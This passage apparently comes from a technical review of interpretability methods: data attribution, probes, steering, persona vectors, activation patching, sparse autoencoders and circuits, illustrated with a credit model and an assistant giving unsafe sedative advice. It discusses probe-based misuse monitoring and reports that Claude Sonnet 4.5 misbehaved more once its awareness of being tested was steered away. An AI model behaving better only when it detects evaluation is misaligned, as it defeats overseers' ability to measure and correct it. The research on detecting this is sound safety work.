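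Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates influence exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run to find how the output changes with each example's weight. The result is a slope, like the −1.5 for the four numbers, so even an exact influence only estimates what happens when an example is removed entirely. The method also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the examples' weights, and many standard procedures do not.

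### Testing the estimates by retraining

Researchers usually test these methods as follows:

1. They draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out, say, 1% of the examples.
2. They retrain the model on each subset and record its loss on a query.
3. They use the attribution method to predict those losses.
4. They calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, and average it over many queries.

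The result, the linear datamodeling score, is 1 if the method ranks the subsets correctly and about 0 if it ranks them at random. It does not measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. If each subset left out one of the four numbers, the estimates would score 1 even though each is a quarter too small.

Random choices in training, such as the starting weights, also affect the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that for an ordinary correlation

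measured score = true score ÷ √(1 + v ÷ R)

where R is the number of retrainings per subset, and v is the variance caused by random choices divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. For an image classifier, v was typically 3.43. Even a perfect method would then score only about 0.48 with one retraining per subset, or 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, v was 0.39, and a perfect method would score about 0.96 with five. By estimating v and correcting for it, Vary and colleagues matched the accuracy of the usual five-retraining test with two to five times fewer retrainings.

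### Scores and costs on language models

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned to follow instructions. MAGIC scored 0.97 when they left out 1% of the fine-tuning data, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC's scores fell as they left out more data. It takes three to five times as much computation as the training run, and developers have to repeat this computation for every query.

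Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the computing resources required by measuring combinations of queries in a single pass through training. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, instead made the approximate methods less resource-intensive by storing compressed gradients for every training example.

| Source | Model | Method | Score | Cost |
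|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B | Exact | 0.97 | 3–5 training runs per query |
| Chen and colleagues | 92 million parameters | Exact | 0.995 | 500 passes for 500 queries |
| Chen and colleagues | 92 million parameters | Combined queries | 0.55 | 100 passes for 500 queries |
| Chen and colleagues | 92 million parameters | Combined queries | 0.39 | 50 passes for 500 queries |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2 small | EK-FAC | 0.39 | 20 hours for 487 queries |
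| Li and colleagues | GPT-2 small | LoRIF | 0.34 | 5 minutes for 487 queries, after storing 511 GiB |

The two exact scores are not directly comparable with the EK-FAC and LoRIF scores. Ilyas and Engstrom, like Chen and colleagues, fixed every random choice so that the retrained models differed from the original only because of the missing data, which means their results describe one particular training run. Developers who plan to train their next model from a new random start would have to average over several such runs.

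Retraining many times was infeasible for Li and colleagues' larger models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B. They instead took one more training step on the examples that LoRIF ranked highest and measured how much more likely the model became to give the queried response. The best scores were 0.99% and 0.39%, respectively. This shows that the examples have some effect, but developers who want to get rid of a behaviour need to know the effect of removing examples, not of training on them further. The tests also covered only fine-tuning data, not the much larger pretraining data.

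### Removing the evidence

The standard test removes training examples at random, but developers would remove those with the highest scores and hope that the behaviour goes away. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tried this on a benchmark of facts. After they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy fell by only 8%. This was partly because the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next word. A fact the model states with 99% confidence therefore has its gradient shrunk to a hundredth. With a loss that lacks this factor, removing TRAK's highest-ranked documents reduced accuracy by 40%. For EK-FAC, the reduction rose from 30% to 46% with this loss and a score based on only the ten most influential words or word fragments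 in each document.

The methods also become less accurate when many documents contain the same fact. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents the model had learned each one from. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents, but with 50 it found less than 10%. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, because the documents and the queries shared distinctive words. Developers should probably try a keyword search before using a more elaborate method.

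If 50 documents all contain a fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, although removing all 50 would make the model forget it. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that choosing examples by their individual scores ignores interactions between them. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their influence scores by training 270 small language models without various groups of sentences. For 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential indirect evidence reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences, but they warn that the scores may not predict the size of the effect.

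Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on all their data and another without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. When only the first model learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences. For patterns like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern, but for facts the best result was 35%. When the training data was Wikipedia, most of the highest-ranked sentences for a fact included only half of it, for example Paris but not France.

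Even perfect attribution might not have given the researchers control over these facts. The full Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts they tested. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one, then trained a new model. It still got about 400 of the 660 right, perhaps by guessing from related facts.

### A refused loan and a piece of bad advice, traced to their data

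The bank's developers could use influence scores to find the past borrowers whose records did most to raise the applicant's risk score. Suppose these are 40 people from her district who are recorded as having defaulted. If 30 of them had repaid but the bank lost the repayment records, the applicant has a strong objection to the refusal. If all 40 defaulted, the bank has explained her score more fully, but her objection to being judged by her neighbours still stands.

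Since the credit model is small, its developers can test the influence scores by retraining it. They can correct the 30 records, retrain the model, and compare its new decisions with the old ones, both for this applicant and for everyone else. The comparison would also reveal side effects that influence scores for a single query don't show.

Showing people influential examples might help them predict a model's mistakes, but the evidence is thin. Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022), in *Responsibility*, recorded how much each training image changed each weight of an image classifier. To explain a decision, they found the most active weight and picked the image that had changed it most. A second network, which had to predict whether the classifier was right, did about 3% better with these images than with no explanation or with images chosen by influence functions. The method describes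 one training run and doesn't predict the effect of retraining. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) argues that retraining is not the only standard for explaining a particular model. However, developers who intend to change the data need explanations that predict what retraining would do.

The assistant's developers have more to gain from attribution, because they can't retrain a commercial model to test every suspicion. The examples that did most to produce the sedative answer might be posts congratulating people who gave up cigarettes overnight, which scores for the words in the user's message could never reveal. But deleting the posts might make the assistant worse at helping smokers, and it wouldn't teach the assistant about withdrawal seizures. Like scores for input words, influence scores can't identify what is missing, such as a warning absent from the training data. *Data Attribution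 Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) notes that the examples that most influenced a model aren't necessarily the right ones to train it on next. The developers would probably do better to add examples about coming off sedatives gradually, then test the assistant on medicines that those examples don't mention.

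## Reading and steering a network's internal directions

Developers can work on a model's activations instead of altering its input or training data. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally. Each layer of a language model produces a list of them, usually thousands long, for every word the model reads or writes. A single number seldom means anything to people, but a pattern across many of them may correspond to something recognisable, such as whether the text is about medicine. Researchers call such a pattern a direction because they treat the list as a point in space and the pattern as a way of moving through that space.

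### How probes and steering work

Suppose an AI assistant's developers want to tell from its activations whether it is warning the user of a danger. For simplicity, imagine that each list of activations has only three numbers. The numbers average (3, 1, 0) in replies with a warning and (1, 1, 1) in other replies. Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (2, 0, −1), which is a direction for warnings.

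To read a new activation h, the developers multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in v and add up the results:

score = 2h₁ + 0h₂ − 1h₃

The average warning scores 6 and the average other reply scores 1, so developers might set a threshold halfway, at 3.5. An activation of (2.5, 4, 0.2) scores 4.8, so it counts as a warning.

A linear probe also compares a weighted sum with a threshold, but it learns its weights w from labelled examples. Training adjusts them until the probability

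p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−w·h))

is close to 1 for examples with the property and close to 0 for the rest. Here w·h is the weighted sum. The model itself stays as it was.

Steering changes the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

Setting α = 1 moves the average for replies without a warning from (1, 1, 1) to (3, 1, 0), the average for replies with a warning. The later layers then work from the altered numbers. A negative α moves the numbers in the opposite direction. Developers usually choose α by trying several values, since a small change may have no effect and a very large one can produce gibberish.

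### What probes can forecast

A probe can sometimes predict a model's answer from its activations before the model has written anything. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) gave the open model Llama 3.1 8B classification questions that it answered after writing out its reasoning. They trained probes on the activations at the last word of the input to predict which answer it would choose. When a probe's confidence passed a level at which about 90% of its forecasts on separate data had been right, they used its forecast and skipped the reasoning. Across 27 datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average and accuracy by at most 1.4%.

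Similar probes predicted whether the model would decline to answer. They made confident predictions for about 83% of cases in a set of harmful and harmless requests, but only about 15% in one of the sets that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions. Over 90% of the confident predictions were correct. The probes did worse when the model's outputs were long, and they could not predict whether an answer would be wrong, which is often what developers most want to know. Ashok and May attribute this last failure to gaps in the model's knowledge. If the assistant never learned about withdrawal seizures, its activations may not distinguish the sedative answer from good advice.

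Later probes for correctness have done better, within limits. Those in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) held up reasonably well on new datasets in the same subject, especially mathematics, but not consistently in a different subject. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports encouraging results for probes for correct code that were trained on one of two benchmarks and tested on the other. However, some of this success may not require looking inside the model. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that ten features of the visible answer predicted correctness on new data at least as well as probes did.

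How early a probe can predict a model's answer depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, while they reasoned about multiple-choice questions. On questions that mostly tested recall, the probes could predict the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, their accuracy began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Simple linear probes failed to predict the answers. The successful probes learned how much weight to give each word in the reasoning, and they worked on the science questions despite being trained only on the easier set.

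Probes are less useful for predicting exact wording. According to *Where's the Plan?* (2026), signs of a word the model will write later appear in particular tasks, such as rhyming, but not in ordinary text.

The most accurate forecaster of a model's behavior may be another opaque model, which predicts the behavior without explaining it. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a copy of a reasoning model to read one of the model's answers and the reasoning behind it, then predict how often the model would repeat the answer and which parts of the question, if removed, would change it. The copy was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text, and used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computation. Training only a small component on top of the copy's existing activations, which is closer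 to probing, worked less well.

All these methods have to be run on a specific input. The assistant's developers can use them to get a warning after a user has sent a message, but not to list before release which messages the assistant will handle badly.

### From short messages to long ones

Google DeepMind uses probes to monitor its Gemini models for misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that probes that worked on short inputs failed on long ones. One reason is that a standard probe averages its scores over all the words. If one word scores 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 1 in a ten-word message but 0.001 in a 10,000-word document. The researchers got better results on long inputs by using the highest scores instead of the average. This did not fix every such failure, and they concluded that probes also need varied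 training data.

A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model already calculates. Kramár and colleagues' best probes were about as accurate as a separate language model that read each input, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. They also tried using the probe for clear cases and the language model for uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. This combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

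### Why most alarms about rare outputs are false

A very accurate probe can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a probe catches 99% of the assistant's bad outputs and gives a false alarm on 1% of the good ones, and that 1 output in 10,000 is bad. In a million outputs, the numbers would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 99 | 1 |
| Good outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

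Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = c × b ÷ [c × b + f × (1 − b)]

where b is the share of outputs that are bad, c the share of bad outputs that the probe catches, and f the share of good outputs that set off a false alarm. For half the alarms to be right, f would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Even confirming such a rate takes a lot of data. The developers would need to see about 30,000 good outputs in a row without an alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher.

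Whether this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the company suspended users because of alarms, it would be wrong about 99 times in 100, and it could not justify a suspension by citing the probe's accuracy. If an alarm only sends the output to a second check, the probe is very useful, because the roughly 1% of outputs it flags include 99% of the bad ones. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the probe's, about 98 bad outputs and 100 good ones would still be flagged, so roughly half the remaining alarms would be right. The result would be worse if both checks confused the same kinds of output.

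### A property can be present without being used

Suppose the bank's credit model is a neural network, and an examiner trains a probe that can predict from its activations whether an applicant was born abroad. The network receives every applicant's address, and if address is correlated with place of birth, the activations will contain information about place of birth whether or not later layers use it. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model discriminates.

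Kutluozen and Internò (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain that linear probes can succeed even on a random transformation of the input, if the transformation is rich enough. In six image models, they found more structure than a random transformation would give, but much less than the simple, linear organisation that a successful probe might suggest. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that probes could read from a language model's activations how much text the model had left to write, but it did not conclude from this that the model uses the estimate.

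Villuri and colleagues' main experiment shows the difference clearly. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed. Half did. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right exactly half the time. Yet when the researchers picked one valid and one invalid conclusion at random, a probe gave the valid one the higher score 96% of the time. (Researchers call this measure the AUROC. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it does not depend on how rare the property is.)

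The researchers then looked for where the information was lost. The model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" also ranked the conclusions well, at 0.89, but the difference was always positive, so the model always answered "yes". Raising the threshold for "yes" by a single fixed amount increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. The information in the activations therefore affected the model's scores but not its answers. In a model with eight billion parameters, the probe ranked conclusions only 0.008 better than the model's own scores did.

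To find out whether a model uses a property, developers have to change how the model represents it and check whether the output changes. The examiner could move the credit model's activations along the direction for foreign birth and compare the risk scores before and after. If the scores stay the same, that direction probably has little influence on them. If they change, the examiner should repeat the test with pushes of the same size in random directions, because any large enough push may change the scores.

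### AxBench: steering against prompting and finetuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a model express a concept. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and gave each method up to 144 short examples per concept. The methods then had to work the concept into replies to ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with it. A language model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the researchers combined the scores as follows:

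overall = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A reply that scores 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method can't score well by mentioning bridges in every reply while ignoring the question. The researchers also tested how well most of the methods detected the concepts in text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
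| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a light form of finetuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA, another light form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

These are averages over two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1 scored no higher on the larger model than on the smaller one. Today's assistants follow instructions far better than either model, so prompting may have an even bigger lead with them, though AxBench's results can't confirm this.

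The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. A small example suggests why. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first rises by 1 when a reply contains a warning, but it also rises with the reply's length. The second rises only with length. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, with weights of (1, −1), to cancel the effect of length. But if developers steer along (1, −1), they also lower the second number, which tracks only length. The difference between averages would be (1, 0), a better direction for steering.

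Sparse autoencoders, which find directions without labelled examples, did poorly partly because of how Wu and colleagues chose and labelled the directions. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched such directions to the tags that users had given to posts on question-and-answer websites, and chose a separate strength for each direction. The results came close to those of LoRA but still fell short of prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen add that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection matters much less to a company that has to fix its assistant than to researchers comparing theories of how networks store concepts.

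Steering works best for broad aims. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested autonomy, sentiment and style at three levels of precision, on three models with seven to nine billion parameters. For autonomy, the levels were expressing it in general, expressing it as self-directed choice, and using the word "self-authored". On Gemma-2-9B, steering with the difference between averages scored 2.76 out of 4 at the broadest level and 0.07 at the most precise, while prompting scored around 3 at every level. The best steering method beat the best prompt in three of the 27 combinations of model, subject and level, and tied in one. The assistant's developers might therefore be able to steer it towards general caution, but they should put a specific warning about stopping sedatives in a prompt.

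### Side effects and variation between inputs

In AxBench, every increase in steering strength made replies less relevant to the instruction. Yang and colleagues, who also found prompting hard to beat, measured the losses that came with the strongest steering effects. One of the best methods came from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which trains steering to imitate what a prompt does to the activations. On Gemma-2-9B, it raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2, but scores on eleven other measures, scaled to a common range, fell by an average of 0.12.

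Some side effects of steering are beneficial. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the direction removed or reversed the gains. This suggests that the directions represent more than one concept, so steering one concept also affects others. That is consistent with Ong and colleagues' finding that steering one behaviour shifted dozens of others.

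A direction that works on average can also fail on particular inputs. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that results varied with the example and the wording of the prompt. More recently, Yang and colleagues built directions from English examples and tested them on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. When steered with the difference between averages, Gemma-2-2B expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but its loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 out of 2. With a tailored prompt, the loss was below 0.02 both in English and in the other languages. If the assistant's developers tested their steering only in English, they could miss a serious loss of fluency in its Korean answers.

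These results fit poorly with Budding and Zednik's expectation that methods which start from a model's parts would help more with intervention than with prediction. Reading activations helps developers predict behaviour, at least on inputs like those in the probe's training data. Altering activations changes behaviour, but usually less cleanly than writing an instruction.

### Persona vectors

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic applied these techniques to character traits. Their persona vectors are directions for traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. This is relevant to the sedative answer, which began by congratulating the user. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure:

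1. Write one instruction that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it.
2. Have the model respond to the same questions under each instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction.
3. Have a second model score the responses for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that fail.
4. Average the activations for each instruction and subtract one average from the other.

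Developers can use the vector to monitor finetuning. They ask the model the same questions before and after, and measure how far its activations have moved along the vector. A shift towards sycophancy is a warning that training has changed the model's character, even if the training data was about something else. They can also find and remove training examples that lie far along the vector.

Steering offers two ways to limit such a change. Developers can subtract the trait's vector whenever the finished model runs, but this brings back the problem of side effects. Or they can add the vector during finetuning and remove it afterwards. If the vector already supplies the trait, finetuning is less likely to build it into the weights.

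Monitoring a trait would be harder if its direction kept changing during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits through the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and early directions could still steer the finished assistant. But the earliest directions had a similarity of only about 0.3 to their final versions, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, so developers who want precise measurements should extract them again as training proceeds. The findings were broadly similar for a second open model, Apertus-8B.

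In *PERSONA* (2026), multiplying a persona vector by a larger number changed most scores on a personality questionnaire roughly in proportion. The dependability score levelled off, perhaps because developers had already trained the model to be reliable. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure could not extract some traits at all, and that some pairs of traits interfered with each other when combined. Developers therefore need to test each trait and each combination before they rely on persona vectors to adjust a model's behaviour, or on scores like those that an MIT interface shows people designing a chatbot (MIT News, *3 Questions*, 2026).

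### When steering is worth the trouble

Steering has a clear advantage over instructions that would defeat their own purpose. Telling a model that it is not being tested, for example, might only draw its attention to the possibility. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Anthropic used steering in such a case when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the measured rate rose to about 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) adds that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

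Side effects of steering mattered less here than they would in a product, because no user saw the steered model's replies. They could still have distorted the result, since steering itself might cause some misbehaviour. Steering with unrelated directions of the same strength would help to show how much of the misbehaviour came from steering itself.

Steering also suits developers who want to vary the strength of a trait continuously or test a change before retraining. They need few examples to steer a model and can switch the steering off at once. For most other purposes, the evidence favours trying a prompt first and then finetuning.

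Even when steering is not the best fix, it can help developers choose one. Suppose a probe shows that information about withdrawal seizures is active while the assistant tells the user to stop her sedative tonight. The assistant has learned something relevant but does not use it in its answer. If strengthening the direction that represents this information produces safer advice, a better prompt may do the same with fewer side effects. If the probe finds nothing, the assistant may never have learned about the danger, and its developers would do better to add training examples or put the facts in the prompt. They can't be certain the information is missing, because a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

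## Taking a network apart into features and circuits

A probe or a steering vector deals with one direction in a network at a time. It doesn't show how earlier layers produced the information in that direction or what later layers do with it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to show both by tracing how the network's parts affect one another. Its most ambitious version would turn a trained network into something like readable source code.

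### Activation patching

Researchers often start by finding out which parts of a network matter for a behaviour. Suppose the assistant gives good advice about coming off diazepam, a well-known sedative, but bad advice about a newer one. Its developers could compare the two cases as follows:

1. They run the message about diazepam and save every activation. The model's score for "gradually" as the next word is 4 points higher than its score for "tonight".
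2. They run the same message with the newer drug's name. Now "gradually" scores 2 points lower than "tonight", a difference of −2.
3. They run the second message again, but at one layer they replace the activations for the drug's name with the saved ones from the diazepam run.
4. They see how far the difference has moved back towards 4.

This is activation patching. The share of the effect that a patch restores is

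share restored = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

where "clean" is the result of the good run, "corrupted" the result of the bad run, and "patched" the result after the swap. If the patch raises the difference from −2 to 2.5, it restores 4.5 ÷ 6, or 75%. By repeating this for every layer and every word, the developers get a map of where the two runs diverge in ways that affect the answer.

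The map covers only the contrast between these two messages, so a component that does essential work in both, such as keeping track of grammar, scores zero. The shares also don't have to add up to 100%. If two components each carry enough information to produce the good advice, patching either one restores everything, and the shares add up to 200%. If the model needs both, patching either one alone restores nothing. These two cases work like the earlier OR and AND lending rules. Also, when researchers disable one component, others may take over. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists this self-repair among the reasons why nearly complete reverse-engineering still looks far out of reach.

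### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps developers know where to change it. They used a form of patching on GPT-J, an older language model, to find the layers that seemed to hold particular facts. Then they edited the weights at different layers to make the model give a new answer, and compared the results.

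The patching results gave no useful guidance about which layer to edit. Edits often worked well in layers that did not seem to contain the fact. Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the task, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In one variant, the patching results were somewhat related to an edit's success, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better.

One possible explanation is that a fact passes through many layers on its way to the output, and an edit can override it at several of them. Patching shows where information passes in the existing model, but editing requires knowing how the model would behave with different weights.

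More recent work on larger models also suggests that facts are not each stored in a single place. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, the individual units of a network. Most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact, so a researcher could still see how the model recalled it. But one neuron in the open model Llama 3.1 8B helps produce the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who disabled this neuron to make the model forget the tool might damage the model's knowledge of the Bible.

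### Sparse autoencoders

A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. Such neurons led many researchers to look for better parts to divide a network into. The leading explanation for them has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. If this is right, researchers need to separate the directions before they can interpret them.

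A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that attempts this. It rewrites each list of activations h as a sum of a few internal features, chosen from a large dictionary:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f, which can't be negative, is how active the feature is. Training looks for the dictionary and the activities that minimise the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

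The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that most features stay at zero.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the dictionary has three features: "medicine" at (1, 0), "danger" at (0, 1) and "overdose" at (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 × medicine + 1.6 × danger, with a total activity of 2.8. It also equals 2 × overdose, with a total activity of 2, so training favors that description. Researchers, or more often a language model, then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

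The description with the fewest features may not be the one the network uses. In the example, later layers might use medicine and danger separately and not use overdose at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

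Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested in 2025 whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting when users of a small model, Gemma 2 9B, wanted help with something harmful. They expected a detector built from a few readable features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and so to do better than an ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar inputs. These included harmful requests disguised in new ways and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

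The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar inputs. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data, and one that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of input but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information the detector needed.

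The features did help the researchers find accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as closing brackets, which they removed before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect the formatting rather than the harmful content. Like attribution scores, the features were useful for suggesting what to check.

### Attribution graphs

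A list of active features still doesn't show how the model got from a question to an answer. An attribution graph adds the connections. Researchers first train readable substitutes for some of the model's components, so that active features in one layer predict the features in later layers. They then run one input and draw an arrow from each feature to every later feature it affects. In the simplest case, an arrow's strength is

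effect = activity of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Texas" feature with an activity of 3 and a connection weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to a feature for saying "Austin". A "capital" feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.4 adds 0.8. If the "Austin" feature's total input is 3.0, the remaining 0.7 comes from parts of the computation that the substitutes did not capture. Researchers keep this remainder in the graph as an error, then remove weak arrows until a person can follow the rest.

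The graph describes the substitutes, so researchers have to test it on the original model. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic did this by replacing the features for Texas with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". That is good evidence that the model worked out the state first and then the capital, at least for this prompt.

Anthropic also reported that the graphs captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. The message about the sedative is longer than that, and every word of the reply would have its own graph. The original graphs also didn't show why a model attends to some words and ignores others, which is the crucial step in the next example.

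### A circuit that withholds the right answer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a study of how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model avoids helping people who say they intend harm. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and the model answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what random guessing would achieve.

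The explanation involves attention heads, components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. Each earlier word has a pattern called a key, and the word that the model is currently processing has a pattern called a query. The better they match, the more attention the head gives to that earlier word. The circuit works roughly like this:

1. As the model reads the options, features for "correct answer" become active on the right one.
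2. When the model is about to answer, features for needing a multiple-choice answer become active. In certain heads, these match the "correct answer" features, so the heads copy the letter of the right option to the output.
3. If the user has announced a harmful purpose, two other kinds of feature become active. Harm-detection features mark harmful phrases, and a feature that the researchers named "refuse and redirect" appears in the query.
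4. In the same heads, these two work against each other and lower the attention score. The two options end up with similar scores, and the wrong one often wins.

The researchers found evidence against two other explanations. In about 93% of cases, the "correct answer" features were still more active on the right option, which suggests the model had not come to treat the wrong answer as correct. The heads were also already attending to the wrong option, which suggests a later layer had not reversed a correct choice. To check step 4, the researchers compared the interaction between harm detection and "refuse and redirect" in one of these heads with the interactions between 1,000 random pairs of features. It was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of those pairs.

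They then intervened on the features. The last column shows their results after applying the patching formula, with 100% as the clean accuracy and 48.1% as the corrupted accuracy.

| Intervention | Accuracy | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 0% |
| Weaken "refuse and redirect" | 93% | 87% |
| Strengthen harm detection on the wrong option | 81% | 63% |
| Weaken harm detection on the right option | no consistent recovery | – |

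Weakening "refuse and redirect" only in the queries of some middle-layer heads also restored accuracy to 93%, which supports the claim that the feature acts through attention. But the last row doesn't fit well, because if harm detection on the right option drives attention away, weakening it should help. The researchers suggest that harm detection may involve many features across many layers, and they also found effects from parts of the activations that their features didn't capture. They present the work as preliminary.

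Weakening one feature restores about 87% of the lost accuracy, but that doesn't mean the feature explains 87% of the computation. The intervention also gives developers little control that they would want. It makes the model answer correctly for someone who has just announced a plan to hurt people, when most developers would presumably prefer an open refusal to any answer, right or wrong. And a test on 129 short questions doesn't show how else weakening the feature would change the model's behavior.

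The circuit prompted the researchers to search for other features that interact with "refuse and redirect" in the same way, and they found one for users who list medical symptoms. When someone asks for a diagnosis, the model tends to give little weight to the symptoms and recommend a doctor, at least partly because of similar interactions. A developer could predict from this that training a model to refuse more requests might make it give less weight to medical details, and then test that.

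### Checking an explanation by swapping its parts

Patching shows that a part matters. Causal abstraction, which Budding and Zednik described as a possible exception to their division, tests a more precise claim about what the part does. In the earlier example of a network that seems to add three numbers in two steps, researchers might think that a certain group of activations holds the first sum. To test this, they run the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and save those activations, which should represent 9. Then they run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and replace the same activations with the saved ones. If the explanation is right, the network should calculate 9 + 3 and output 12 instead of 6.

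Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and calculate

accuracy of the explanation = swaps with the predicted output ÷ all swaps

This is close to what developers want from an explanation, because it has to predict the results of interventions in advance. However, a high score covers only the kinds of input that the researchers tried. The network might add small numbers as explained but handle large ones differently. Researchers also have to limit how they search for the matching activations, because they can make a wrong explanation fit if they allow any translation between it and the network, however complicated. Similarly, a flexible enough probe can read a property that the network never uses.

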